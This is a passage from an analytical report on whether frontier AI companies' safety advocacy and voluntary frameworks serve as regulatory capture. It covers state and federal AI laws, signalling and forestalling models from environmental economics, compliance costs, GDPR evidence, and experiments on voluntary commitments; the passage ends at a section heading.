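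Erickson's column proposes another test of sincerity, which is whether a company will accept legal liability. Audit costs barely grow with a company's size, whereas liability grows with the harm its products do, so a company that isn't seeking protection from competition should be willing to accept liability. Support for strict liability would be good evidence that a company is sincere, but opposition would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because a company might reasonably prefer rules that prevent a catastrophe to lawsuits that follow one.

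Sacks thinks Anthropic's lobbying shows that its safety advocacy is meant to limit competition. After Amodei's November essay, he contrasted the "high-minded words" with the "mercenary deeds" of the company's political staff. The leaked bill supports his claim that the company's words and deeds differ, but weak enforcement and a broad override of state law would be an odd way to burden competitors, which suggests a different kind of self-interest.

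Motives may also be mixed, and Amodei may not know how much the commercial benefit affects his judgement. A law's effects are easier to study because they don't depend on anyone's intentions. If safety rules protect incumbents, compliance should take a larger share of revenue at smaller rivals than at incumbents, fewer companies should enter the market, and open-weight developers should delay or cancel releases.

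A law could have such effects and still be worth having. Kahn accepts that restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he thinks the public is better off with the rules.

The evidence from AI is early and limited. The gap between the best open and closed models held steady through SB 53's first six months in force, and the law did not visibly drive open-weight developers out of the competition. But six months is a short time, and SB 53 does not make developers wait for approval, so this is weak evidence about the effects of the testing system that Sacks opposes.

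## The view that voluntary safety work keeps binding law weak

Unlike Sacks and Andreessen, who fear that safety-minded companies will bring about too much law, other critics expect these companies to bring about too little. These critics think legislators see published frameworks and voluntary tests and conclude that the industry is already handling the problem, so strict bills fail and mild ones pass. Using voluntary action to prevent or weaken a binding law is called *forestalling*.

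A company can profit from forestalling a law even if its voluntary safety work is good. Suppose a strict law would cost a developer $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing. A voluntary programme that costs $10 million and cuts that chance to 30% lowers the developer's total expected cost from $50 million to $40 million. A rival facing the same law saves an expected $20 million without running a programme of its own. Forestalling can therefore benefit the whole industry, and a company may do it without trying to disadvantage its competitors.

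### Two groups of critics

One group studies harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* (2025) argues that fear of future catastrophe often overshadowed these harms in policy debates and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. It says this fear also brought governments closer to the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies.

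The other group worries about catastrophe and wants laws that can stop a dangerous model. Its members object that a company can rewrite or drop its own safety framework when it becomes inconvenient.

The two groups agree on a good deal, including that a company's promises are a poor guide to what it will do when a bill would make them binding. AI Now says SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, covered only a very narrow class of models, but it still criticises the technology companies that fought the bill and faults Anthropic for hedging its support. It also points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a modest safety measure.

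Critics who hold this view disagree about what a good law would cover. Mandatory tests for help with biological weapons would not protect a tenant whom a screening algorithm wrongly rejects, and a strong discrimination law would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Critics concerned with discrimination therefore think that safety frameworks address the wrong subject, while those concerned with catastrophe think the frameworks address the right one but lack enforcement.

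### What experts feared in early 2024

Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulatory capture might look like in the United States. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models.

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all. Their examples included lax requirements in a binding law, exemptions for particular companies, and reliance on self-regulation. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of them doubted that this applied to AI. One said developers had not yet had enough commercial success to be pursuing it. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds,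 given Anthropic's revenue, and the second doesn't apply to developers who can build competitive models cheaply.

The interviewer also showed the experts a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10.

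The experts broadly agreed, but these numbers don't measure how far agenda-setting changed any law. The researchers found some interviewees through referrals, and asking specifically about capture may have encouraged people to see it. Even so, most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The United States had no frontier AI law in force at the time, so the study is better evidence of the experts' fears than of later events.

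### When a company's framework becomes the first draft

An executive at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that voluntary policies like Anthropic's were in effect setting "the agenda for regulation". Later events partly support this. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

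The starting text matters because legislators tend to debate the text they are given. If they start with a company's framework, they are likely to ask which topics it should cover and how often the company should update it. With no starting text, they might instead ask whether developers should need a licence, or who should pay when a model causes harm. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before a proposal exists may be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like.

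Lawmakers can leave out some voluntary commitments when they turn company practice into law. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a framework, but doesn't require the promise to pause that Anthropic's 2023 policy contained.

The two suspicions about safety-minded companies are compatible, because a weak law can still burden competitors. A former congressional staffer suggested in the same interviews that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which would spare them new spending while requiring their rivals to catch up.

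However, a law can borrow from a company's framework without being weak. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, though critical of the companies, accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting them lead, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace. The frameworks also did not limit what California's legislators would consider. The legislators passed SB 1047, which went beyond any company's promises.

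Some of the experts also worried that companies would shift legal duties from themselves to the businesses that use their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this concern. In its model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist adapts that system to a particular use. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard would. An intuitive explanation is that the developer does less safety work when it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both lead to better safety and performance than no regulation. The result is derived mathematically, not from observation. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid the problem by regulating developers directly.

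### Safety tools as arguments against oversight

Technical safety work can also weaken the law less obviously. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) adapts legal scholar Tim Wu's theory of how file-sharing networks dealt with copyright law. A company can use technology to *avoid* a law, by arranging its activities so that the law no longer seems to apply, or to *change* the law, by influencing what legislators require.

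Most of their examples of avoidance concern privacy. One is federated learning, which protects users' privacy by training a model on their own devices, so the company never collects their data in one place. In 2021, Google told European officials that techniques like this would make it difficult to comply with parts of the draft AI Act, because the company could not give regulators access to datasets it didn't hold. This gave Google an argument against the rule requiring that access.

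Safety testing is Yew and Judge's main example of change. Developers say their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which supports relying on voluntary frameworks. They also say the science of testing is too young for detailed legislation. Amodei wrote in his 2024 letter on SB 1047 that its "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the field was nascent. Developers then fund research to improve the tests, which makes their frameworks more credible while binding rules are delayed. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to contain a wildfire.

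The two claims about testing can both be true, because a test can be good enough to inform a company's decision and still too unreliable to justify a fine. But a developer that releases a model because its tests found no serious danger is already relying on those tests when the public has the most at stake. It should explain to legislators why a regulator could not rely on them too.

Amodei's call for mandatory testing in June 2026 counts against the most cynical reading, because a company that only wanted an excuse could have kept calling the science immature. But by then that argument had supported the case against detailed rules for two years, while models became far more capable.

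Yew and Judge show how companies can use the tools as arguments, but not that those arguments changed a legislator's vote. They also don't claim that the tools fail to protect people. Both have ties to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on keeping advanced AI under human control, so the two groups of critics overlap.

### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to quantify the industry's influence. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. The mechanism closest to forestalling binding law through voluntary safety work is "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics or safety without taking meaningful action.

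Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found, then settled their differences by discussion. They recorded 249 instances and found none in 11 of the articles. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16.

A count like this can show that journalists have reported a tactic and give other researchers a list of things to look for, but it can't show how common the tactic is. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from three periods around international AI summits. The other 25 came from a collection of articles about regulation and capture that researchers had put together. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, so the result depends heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying is also common, though most of it doesn't make the news. Wei and colleagues cite a finding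 that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

The labels also required a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. More importantly, the study counts methods, not outcomes. A company that lobbied successfully for an excellent law would add to the total, although that would not be regulatory capture.

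Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their clearest complaint about voluntary rules is that the drafters of the EU Code of Practice made human rights protections optional, but this comes from earlier work, not from the count. Apart from public argument, the category they found most often was evasion of the law, including disputed readings and outright violations of privacy, copyright, antitrust and labour rules. That supports AI Now's concern about unenforced laws more than it supports the claim that safety frameworks prevent new ones.

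### Talent and political attention

Some advocates who worry about catastrophe think company safety work does the most harm through the people it recruits. In most industries, an activist who joins a company's lobbying team has changed sides, but many people in AI safety see a job on a frontier developer's policy team as a good way to serve the cause. The developer gains their expertise, contacts and reputation, and its proposals may get a friendlier reception than an oil company's would. Legislatures and independent groups lose people who could have drafted stricter laws.

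Voluntary safety work can keep binding law weak even if everyone involved is sincere. A company is unlikely to keep funding a policy team whose proposals would seriously damage its business, and employees who own shares or hope to influence the company from inside may avoid making such proposals. Critics who hold this view generally exempt technical safety research, because safer models are usually better products and the company's interests there are closer to the public's.

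The field may be so small that a few dozen career choices could matter. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimates that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. But her estimate covers safety work in general, while the argument is mainly about policy staff. Hiring also weakens independent lawmaking only when it draws people away from that work, for example from a Senate office, and not when they would otherwise have gone into ordinary software. The advocates have an interest here too, since their organisations compete with developers for the same recruits.

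Keeping safety-minded people out of the companies also has a drawback. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, argues that as developers keep their most capable models for internal use, a developer willing to warn the public about a critical risk "could make all the difference". Leicht thinks Anthropic could probably play that role while building frontier models, but that its policy and political goals make it much harder to do both. Legislators can more easily dismiss a company's warning as lobbying when the company is also promoting a bill.

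### Whether modest laws lead to stricter ones

Supporters of modest laws reply that a weak law can make a stronger one possible. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish yearly summaries starting in 2027. Officials who handle the reports learn what information to ask for, and legislators get evidence that doesn't come through a company's lobbyists. California would have had neither this experience nor this evidence if it had waited for a bill as strict as SB 1047.

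A related argument for voluntary policies is that they benefit the public whether political will for regulation is strong or weak. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 defence of Anthropic's approach, describes its author's earlier hope that company practices would become a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong. If it was weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

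The reasoning assumes that voluntary practices don't reduce the political will for binding law, but critics say they do. Researchers have tested for this effect in experiments on other voluntary programmes. Modest laws carry a similar risk, because a legislature that has just passed an AI safety law can tell voters it has acted and turn to other issues. A federal ceiling like the one critics saw in Anthropic's draft bill could also stop states from building on their first laws.

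The best evidence so far for the reply is that Illinois's law requires independent audits, which California had left out of its law the year before. But the requirement does not take effect until 2028, so opponents have time to weaken it before anyone has complied with it.

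## Whether stricter rules would profit the companies that ask for them

Economists have described companies that want stricter laws, as well as companies that try to prevent them. A company that wants a stricter law does more than current law requires, which economists call *overcompliance*, and hopes the government will then make its competitors do the same. It profits by *raising rivals' costs*, because the new rule costs it something but costs its competitors more.

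*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows when this strategy can succeed. The paper is about pollution, but Anthropic followed a similar sequence when it adopted a voluntary policy in 2023 and later endorsed SB 53.

### How the model works

Two companies sell the same product. Each can make it cheaply in a way that harms other people, or use a cleaner method that costs more. One company, the leader, is better at the cleaner method. Both companies know what the method costs, but the government knows only that the leader's added cost is either low or high, and roughly how likely each is.

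1. The leader chooses a method while there is no rule. The rival always uses the cheap method, since it has nothing to gain from stricter regulation.
2. The government sees what the leader chose, revises its estimate of the cost, and decides whether to require the cleaner method of both companies.
3. The companies compete again, with or without the rule.

The government would learn nothing if the leader just announced that compliance is cheap, because the leader would gain from the rule whether costs were low or high and would say so either way. Using the cleaner method voluntarily is more convincing because it lowers the leader's profit, and lowers it more when the method is expensive.

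In Denicolò's model, the government wants only to maximise public welfare, but a company can still profit from a rule just by demonstrating that the rule is affordable. This doesn't require lobbying money or corrupt officials, unlike Stigler's theory, in which politicians sell regulation to the highest bidder.

The strategy works only under four conditions:

- The leader earns more with the rule than without it, even if its own compliance costs are high.
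- The rule benefits the public if compliance costs are low, and harms it if they are high.
- The government would not regulate on the basis of what it already believes.
- The leader cares enough about later profits to give up some profit now.

The second and third conditions are needed because the signal must be able to change the government's decision. If the government would regulate whatever the cost, or refuse to regulate whatever the cost, information about cost would make no difference. And if it already planned to regulate, the leader could wait for the rule without paying for a demonstration.

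### A worked example

In Denicolò's example, the highest price any customer would pay is 1 and the cheap method costs nothing. The cleaner method adds either 0 or 1/8 to the leader's cost per unit. The rival's cost is always 1/4 higher than the leader's when both use the cleaner method. Each company chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output into account. If a company's unit cost is *a* and its competitor's is *b*, it earns (1 − 2*a* + *b*)²/9, which gives these results:

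| | Leader's profit | Rival's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| **Rule, low cost** | 0.174 | 0.028 | 0.417 |
| **Rule, high cost** | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.500 |

The rule raises the leader's profit by 56% if costs are low and by 27% if they are high. The rival loses at least three quarters of its profit, and customers pay more. Whether the public gains overall depends on how much harm the cheap method does. If the harm is between 0.109 and 0.245 per unit, the rule benefits the public overall only when costs are low.

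The leader gains only because the rival's disadvantage of 1/4 is larger than the leader's own added cost. If the two were equal, the leader would earn the same as before the rule.

By the same formula, a leader with high costs would also overcomply if later profits carry a weight of more than about 1.65. While it uses the cleaner method alone, it earns (1 − 2/8)²/9, or 0.0625, so it gives up 0.0486. If the government responds with a rule, the leader later earns 0.0295 more than it would have without one. Dividing 0.0486 by 0.0295 gives the threshold of about 1.65.

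The weight can be greater than 1 because the later period can last longer than the first. Suppose the leader overcomplies for one year and values each following year's profit 10% less than the previous year's. A rule that then lasts two years has a weight of about 1.7, just over the cut-off.

Below 1.65, only a low-cost leader overcomplies, so the government can take overcompliance as proof that the rule is affordable. Above 1.65, a high-cost leader has reason to imitate a low-cost one. If the government always regulated in response, every leader would overcomply and the government would learn nothing from it. Denicolò finds two possible outcomes in this range. In one, no leader overcomplies and the government never regulates. In the other, which he thinks more reasonable, high-cost leaders sometimes overcomply, and the government sometimes regulates when it sees overcompliance.

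Mistakes can be frequent in the second outcome. With the same costs as in the example, assume that the rule is worth having only if the chance that costs are low is at least one in three. The government initially puts that chance at one in five, and later profits have a weight of 2. Of 100 such industries, 20 have low costs, and all 20 of their leaders overcomply. So do 40 of the 80 high-cost leaders. The government sees 60 leaders overcomplying, exactly a third of which have low costs, and regulates about 49 of their industries. In about 33 of those 49, the rule does more harm than good.

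### Keeping a newcomer out

Denicolò also describes a version closer to what Sacks and Andreessen fear. The leader is the only company in the market, and a newcomer must pay a fixed 0.1 to enter. The newcomer is just as good at the cleaner method, which now adds either 1/8 or 1/4 to each company's costs.

The newcomer would earn 0.111 without the rule, so it would enter. The rule reduces that to at most 0.085, which doesn't cover the cost of entry, so the newcomer stays out. The incumbent's costs rise too, but it keeps its monopoly and earns 0.191 or 0.141, compared with 0.111 if it had to share the market. An incumbent can therefore profit from a rule even if it is no better at following it than anyone else.

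Overcompliance costs more here because the incumbent sacrifices monopoly profits. A low-cost incumbent needs later profits to have a weight of at least 0.73, and a high-cost incumbent needs a weight of at least 3.71. The result also depends on the rule applying to the newcomer, which can enter as before if the law exempts small companies.

In *Frontrunners and Laggards*, Urpelainen also finds that companies may act voluntarily to bring about regulation that raises barriers to entry. In his model this isn't always bad for society, because the regulator gets a more accurate estimate of compliance costs. A legislator may learn something true from a company's voluntary work even if the company does it for profit.

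### Two cases from environmental law

Forestalling and signalling both begin with a company doing more than the law requires. Denicolò distinguishes them by how the company responds to a proposed stricter rule. A company that is forestalling would prefer no rule, while one that is signalling welcomes the rule and may lobby for it. Models of forestalling also usually assume that companies in an industry have similar interests. In the signalling model their interests conflict, so a split in the industry is a further clue that a company is signalling.

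Denicolò's first case is the oil company Arco. In 1992 California's Air Resources Board adopted petrol standards that would make refining considerably more expensive. The industry's trade association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest company, supported them. It had developed a cleaner petrol, EC-X, in the 1980s and had asked the board to consider basing the new standards on it. A 2005 study by J. Brown, which Denicolò cites, found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules were tightened. That suggests Arco gained, although concentration can rise for other reasons and doesn't measure Arco's profits.

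The chemical company DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons, which were used as refrigerants and propellants and damage the ozone layer. In the mid-1980s it left an alliance of producers and began lobbying for tighter regulation. DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the regulation came. The public also gained from the protection of the ozone layer, so DuPont's profit is not evidence that the rule was bad.

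Anthropic partly passes this test for signalling, because it has asked for binding rules and supported Massachusetts provisions that OpenAI and Google opposed. However, the test compares a rule with no rule, and a company may support a mild law because it expects a harsher one otherwise. Denicolò recognises a similar problem when a stricter law follows voluntary action, since the companies may have tried and failed to prevent that law, or may have prevented an even stricter one.

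The test also can't distinguish a profit motive from conviction, because a company that sincerely wanted the whole industry to be safer would lobby for the rule too. Judging whether the rule would be profitable requires looking at who must obey it and what compliance costs.

### Which developers the laws cover

The New York and Illinois laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The state figures below come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a Senate-passed text of SB 315. The federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would use the same compute threshold but different financial thresholds.

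| Text | Basic duties | Published framework | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | More than 10^26 operations | Also more than $500 million in annual revenue | None required |
| **RAISE Act, as amended** | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None required |
| **SB 315** | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yearly audit of developers with framework duties |
| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | More than 10^26 operations | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Yearly audit of developers with framework duties; ongoing assessment above $5 billion in revenue if AI development spending is at least $10 billion, both over 36 months |

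In practice, the developers that must publish frameworks under the state laws are very large. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among them. xAI had a model above the compute threshold by May 2026, according to estimates that CSIS cites. It almost certainly passes the revenue test too, because its affiliates include the social network X. Google and Meta far exceed the revenue requirement, so their status depends on computing power. Their most advanced models are probably above the compute threshold, although outsiders can usually only estimate this.

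Few small companies reach even the first threshold. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips make this cheaper, so the threshold will gradually cover more developers unless legislators change it.

Most AI start-ups don't train such models. New York's law does not treat companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer itself uses, so a start-up that lightly retrains someone else's open-weight model should also fall outside it.

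The hardest case is a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered it, since the New York State Senate's bill text applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. The laboratory now has only the basic duties, even if its models are as dangerous as Anthropic's.

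The FRONTIER Act would cover more of these companies. Its revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the figure in the state laws. A start-up that spent $1 billion on AI development and took in $60 million over that period would need a framework and a yearly audit, which no state now requires of it. If the charge that safety rules burden start-ups applies to any of the four texts, it applies most to this part of the FRONTIER Act, though few start-ups can spend $1 billion on development.

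The bill also protects newcomers by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, review the thresholds at least every two years, with the power to raise them but not lower them. This partly answers Ball's worry that a threshold written for today's leaders will later apply to smaller firms. But if smaller companies' models came to pose catastrophic risks, as California's legislature warned in SB 53 that they might, Congress would have to lower the FRONTIER Act's thresholds itself.

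### What compliance costs

There are few good public estimates of what these laws cost a developer. Kiowa County Press quotes an opponent of California's bill who called it "overly prescriptive and burdensome", and reports that NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged a veto in New York. Such warnings probably overstate the cost. Urpelainen treats it as an established pattern that environmental rules cost companies less than was estimated before the rules took effect.

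The California law seems to cost a company like Anthropic very little extra, judging by the duties it imposes. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, but they can include the information in a *model card*, the technical document that leading developers already release with their models. A large developer that has no model card, framework or process for reporting incidents has to create all three.

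New York also imposes costs by requiring large developers to file a statement identifying their owners and pay a share of the new oversight office's expenses. The statute calls for "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify in proportion to what. If every developer paid the same amount, a company with $600 million in revenue would pay about a hundred times as large a percentage of its revenue as one with $60 billion. If shares were proportional to revenue, both would pay the same percentage.

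The Illinois audits are likely to cost more, since the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The timing also favors existing developers. Companies that already qualify have about eighteen months to prepare, while a developer that first qualifies after the duty starts has 90 days, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. If few auditors are suitable, a new developer could struggle to meet that deadline.

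The penalties in New York's law are too small to drive a well-funded competitor out of the market. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and each later violation can cost up to $3 million. However, a large developer also needs a current filing to operate a frontier model in the state.

The federal bill could cost companies more. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists maximum penalties of $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million a day for violating an emergency order. Suppose the bill's framework and audit duties cost a developer $10 million a year, the invented figure used earlier for Anthropic. Over three years, that would be 3% of development spending for a company just above the $1 billion threshold, and 0.3% for one that spent $10 billion. Revenue is a poor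 measure of what a company can afford when investors pay most of its bills, but by that measure the smaller company's burden could reach 60% if it took in only $50 million over the same three years.

### Market concentration after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers better evidence of what a demanding technology law can do to small competitors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Shortly after the law took effect, websites used about 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook increased their relative shares.

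*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

Google and Facebook didn't need to have asked for the law in order to benefit from it in this way. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely.

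The GDPR applies to companies of almost every size, whereas the state AI laws place their main duties on a handful of the richest. The GDPR also gave websites a reason to drop small suppliers, because they could be held responsible for how their suppliers handled visitors' data. The AI laws give customers no similar reason. A hospital that buys access to a start-up's model is not a frontier developer, and it takes on no duties under these laws by choosing the start-up over OpenAI.

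Large customers could still create the same pressure unofficially by asking every AI supplier for the audit report that Illinois requires only of the biggest. An exempt start-up would then have to pay for an audit or lose the sale. The GDPR studies don't show how likely this is, but they suggest watching what customers buy as well as what the law requires.

### Whether the model's conditions hold for AI

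The leader in Denicolò's example profits because its rival is much worse at complying. The largest AI developers seem to differ little in their ability to comply with the rules states have passed so far, since they were already publishing frameworks. If the leader's own added cost were zero and the rival's disadvantage fell from 1/4 to 1/100, the rule in the example would raise the leader's profit by 2% instead of 56%.

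Exempting the rival can even reverse the result. If only the leader must use the cleaner method and its costs are high, the leader's profit falls from 0.111 to 0.0625, while the rival's rises to 0.141. Revenue thresholds have this effect for any start-up small enough to escape the heavier duties but good enough to compete. Anthropic's 2025 proposal to legislators also covered only the largest developers. CSIS was surprised that it left out security measures, such as protecting model weights, which every other framework in its comparison included. A large company trying to burden poorer competitors would have had good reason to include them, because they are expensive.

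The competitors that a disclosure law could burden are therefore mainly other large companies that do less safety work or disclose less of it. Meta is a plausible example. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta lobbied against SB 1047 and opposed the RAISE Act through three affiliated groups. A rival facing high compliance costs would be expected to oppose such bills, but Meta may also have thought they were bad. xAI took no public position on SB 53, which is harder to explain if the law threatened its business.

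Mandatory testing and waiting periods could produce larger gains or losses. A company with years of testing experience might pass quickly while its competitors waited. But the company with the most capable model would probably be the first to reach a danger threshold and have to stop. Anthropic could lose its lead during the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed if a rival's model was still below the threshold. Whether Anthropic would profit from such a rule depends on details that legislators have not settled and on which company is ahead when it takes effect.

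Some legislators would support a rule only if complying with it cost little. Voluntary safety work can persuade only them, because someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people would accept very expensive rules, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would reject even cheap ones. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, may also think a rule is worthwhile only at low cost. When she signed the RAISE Act, she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, and she later signed a version closer to California's.

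It is less clear whether governments would have acted anyway. California's legislature had already passed the stricter SB 1047, so it didn't need a demonstration from Anthropic. Newsom, who vetoed that bill, better fits Denicolò's hesitant government. But he also had his expert group's report, and there is no way to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced him beyond that.

Later profits clearly matter to frontier developers, whose investors are paying for future growth. In the model, that makes voluntary action a less reliable signal, because even a company with high costs may find it worth the expense. But the payoff is uncertain, because Congress could override the state laws within a few years and a technical lead in AI can disappear even sooner.

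A voluntary practice also reveals more about what a strict law would cost a company when the practice itself is expensive. Delaying a valuable model to finish safety tests therefore reveals much more than publishing a framework, which costs little and which the company can revise later. Even a convincing demonstration by Anthropic would reveal only Anthropic's costs. The government in Denicolò's model already knows how much worse the rival is at complying, but a real legislature has to learn this from the rivals, who have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

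## Whether voluntary commitments are kept, and whether they replace law

Critics who think voluntary safety work keeps law weak assume that it satisfies voters, campaigners or officials who would otherwise demand a law. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments on environmental promises. AI companies have made two broad sets of promises, to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and outsiders have since tried to score them.

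### Experiments on environmental promises

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked Americans whether they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then asked again after describing a hypothetical voluntary step. In one version, all food and drink manufacturers would use at least 30% recycled material in their plastic containers, and in a more ambitious version they would use at least 70%. A follow-up question changed the share of companies taking part from all to half, or from half to all.

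The experiments covered six issues, including tuna fishing, car fuel efficiency and wind turbines that kill birds. The voters were 1,708 American adults. The activists were 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition. The officials, 923 in one experiment and 608 in another, included mayors, council members, legislators and their staff.

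Support for the strict rules fell in all three groups. The table, from the study's *Supporting Information* (2018), shows the average change on a 100-point scale for the activists and the first sample of officials. It compares people's original answers with their answers to the first scenario they read on each issue.

| | All companies, ambitious step | All companies, modest step | Half of companies, ambitious step | Half of companies, modest step |
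|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audubon supporters** | −20 | −15 | −6 | −4 |
| **Petition signers** | −20 | −12 | −3 | −1 |
| **Officials** | −12 | −8 | −2 | −1 |

A modest step by the whole industry reduced support for regulation much more than an ambitious step by half of it. Some of the modest steps were very small. In one scenario, car makers promised that every new car would get at least 40 miles per gallon by 2020, when federal rules already called for an average of about 38 to 39. Among activists and officials, ambitious steps reduced support somewhat more than modest ones. Ordinary adults responded to the number of companies taking part but not to how ambitious the steps were.

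The second experiment, with 608 officials, tested finer gradations of company participation. Support for the rule fell by 4 or 5 points when 75% of companies joined, by 7 to 11 points at 95%, and by 12 to 16 points when every company joined, depending on how early in the survey the issue came up. A company that hopes to forestall a law therefore needs nearly all of its competitors to join, and one prominent holdout gives advocates of the law a useful argument.

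These results warrant caution, partly because only about 9% of the officials invited to the first experiment completed it, and 6% of those invited to the second. More than three quarters of those who did worked in local government. Malhotra and colleagues also tested whether asking people the same question twice prompted them to change their answers, and found little sign of it in two later experiments with about 4,000 people. More important for AI, respondents had to assume that companies would take the voluntary steps, so they never had to judge whether a promise was believable.

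### Experiments that found little effect, or the opposite

The result for voters has not held up well. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies' promises. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle deposit laws.

For the second experiment they chose insecticides that harm bees, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest drop in support. They also gave all participants arguments against regulation, to make opposing it easier. Reading about Walmart's efforts still raised support for regulation slightly, by about 3 points out of 100. When they repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide promise, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who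 passed a check that they had taken in the scenario.

The researchers think a promise affects support for regulation in two opposing ways. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for regulation. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support.

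In two studies, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, measured public support for laws requiring a practice that a company had just adopted, in areas such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. They found that a company's announcement can increase support for such a law, though the effect depends on a person's politics. Kim and colleagues, apparently describing this work, call the increase moderate and say it was strongest among conservatives. One possible reason is that the announcement draws attention to a problem people had not thought needed a law.

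The researchers asked about different kinds of law, which may explain part of the disagreement. Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about rules that went well beyond the voluntary step, such as banning plastic packaging when companies had offered to recycle more of it. Dana and Nadler asked about turning the voluntary step itself into law. If the same pattern held for AI, published safety frameworks would increase support for a law like SB 53, which requires frameworks, and reduce support for licensing or a power to block models. Anthropic and its critics would both be partly right. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Walmart experiment included a complete ban and support was still slightly higher overall.

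Kim and colleagues tested only the general public, so the results for activists and officials still come only from the original study. Those groups probably matter more for AI law, since few voters follow the details of framework requirements and audit deadlines.

### Delay, and the danger of showing what is possible

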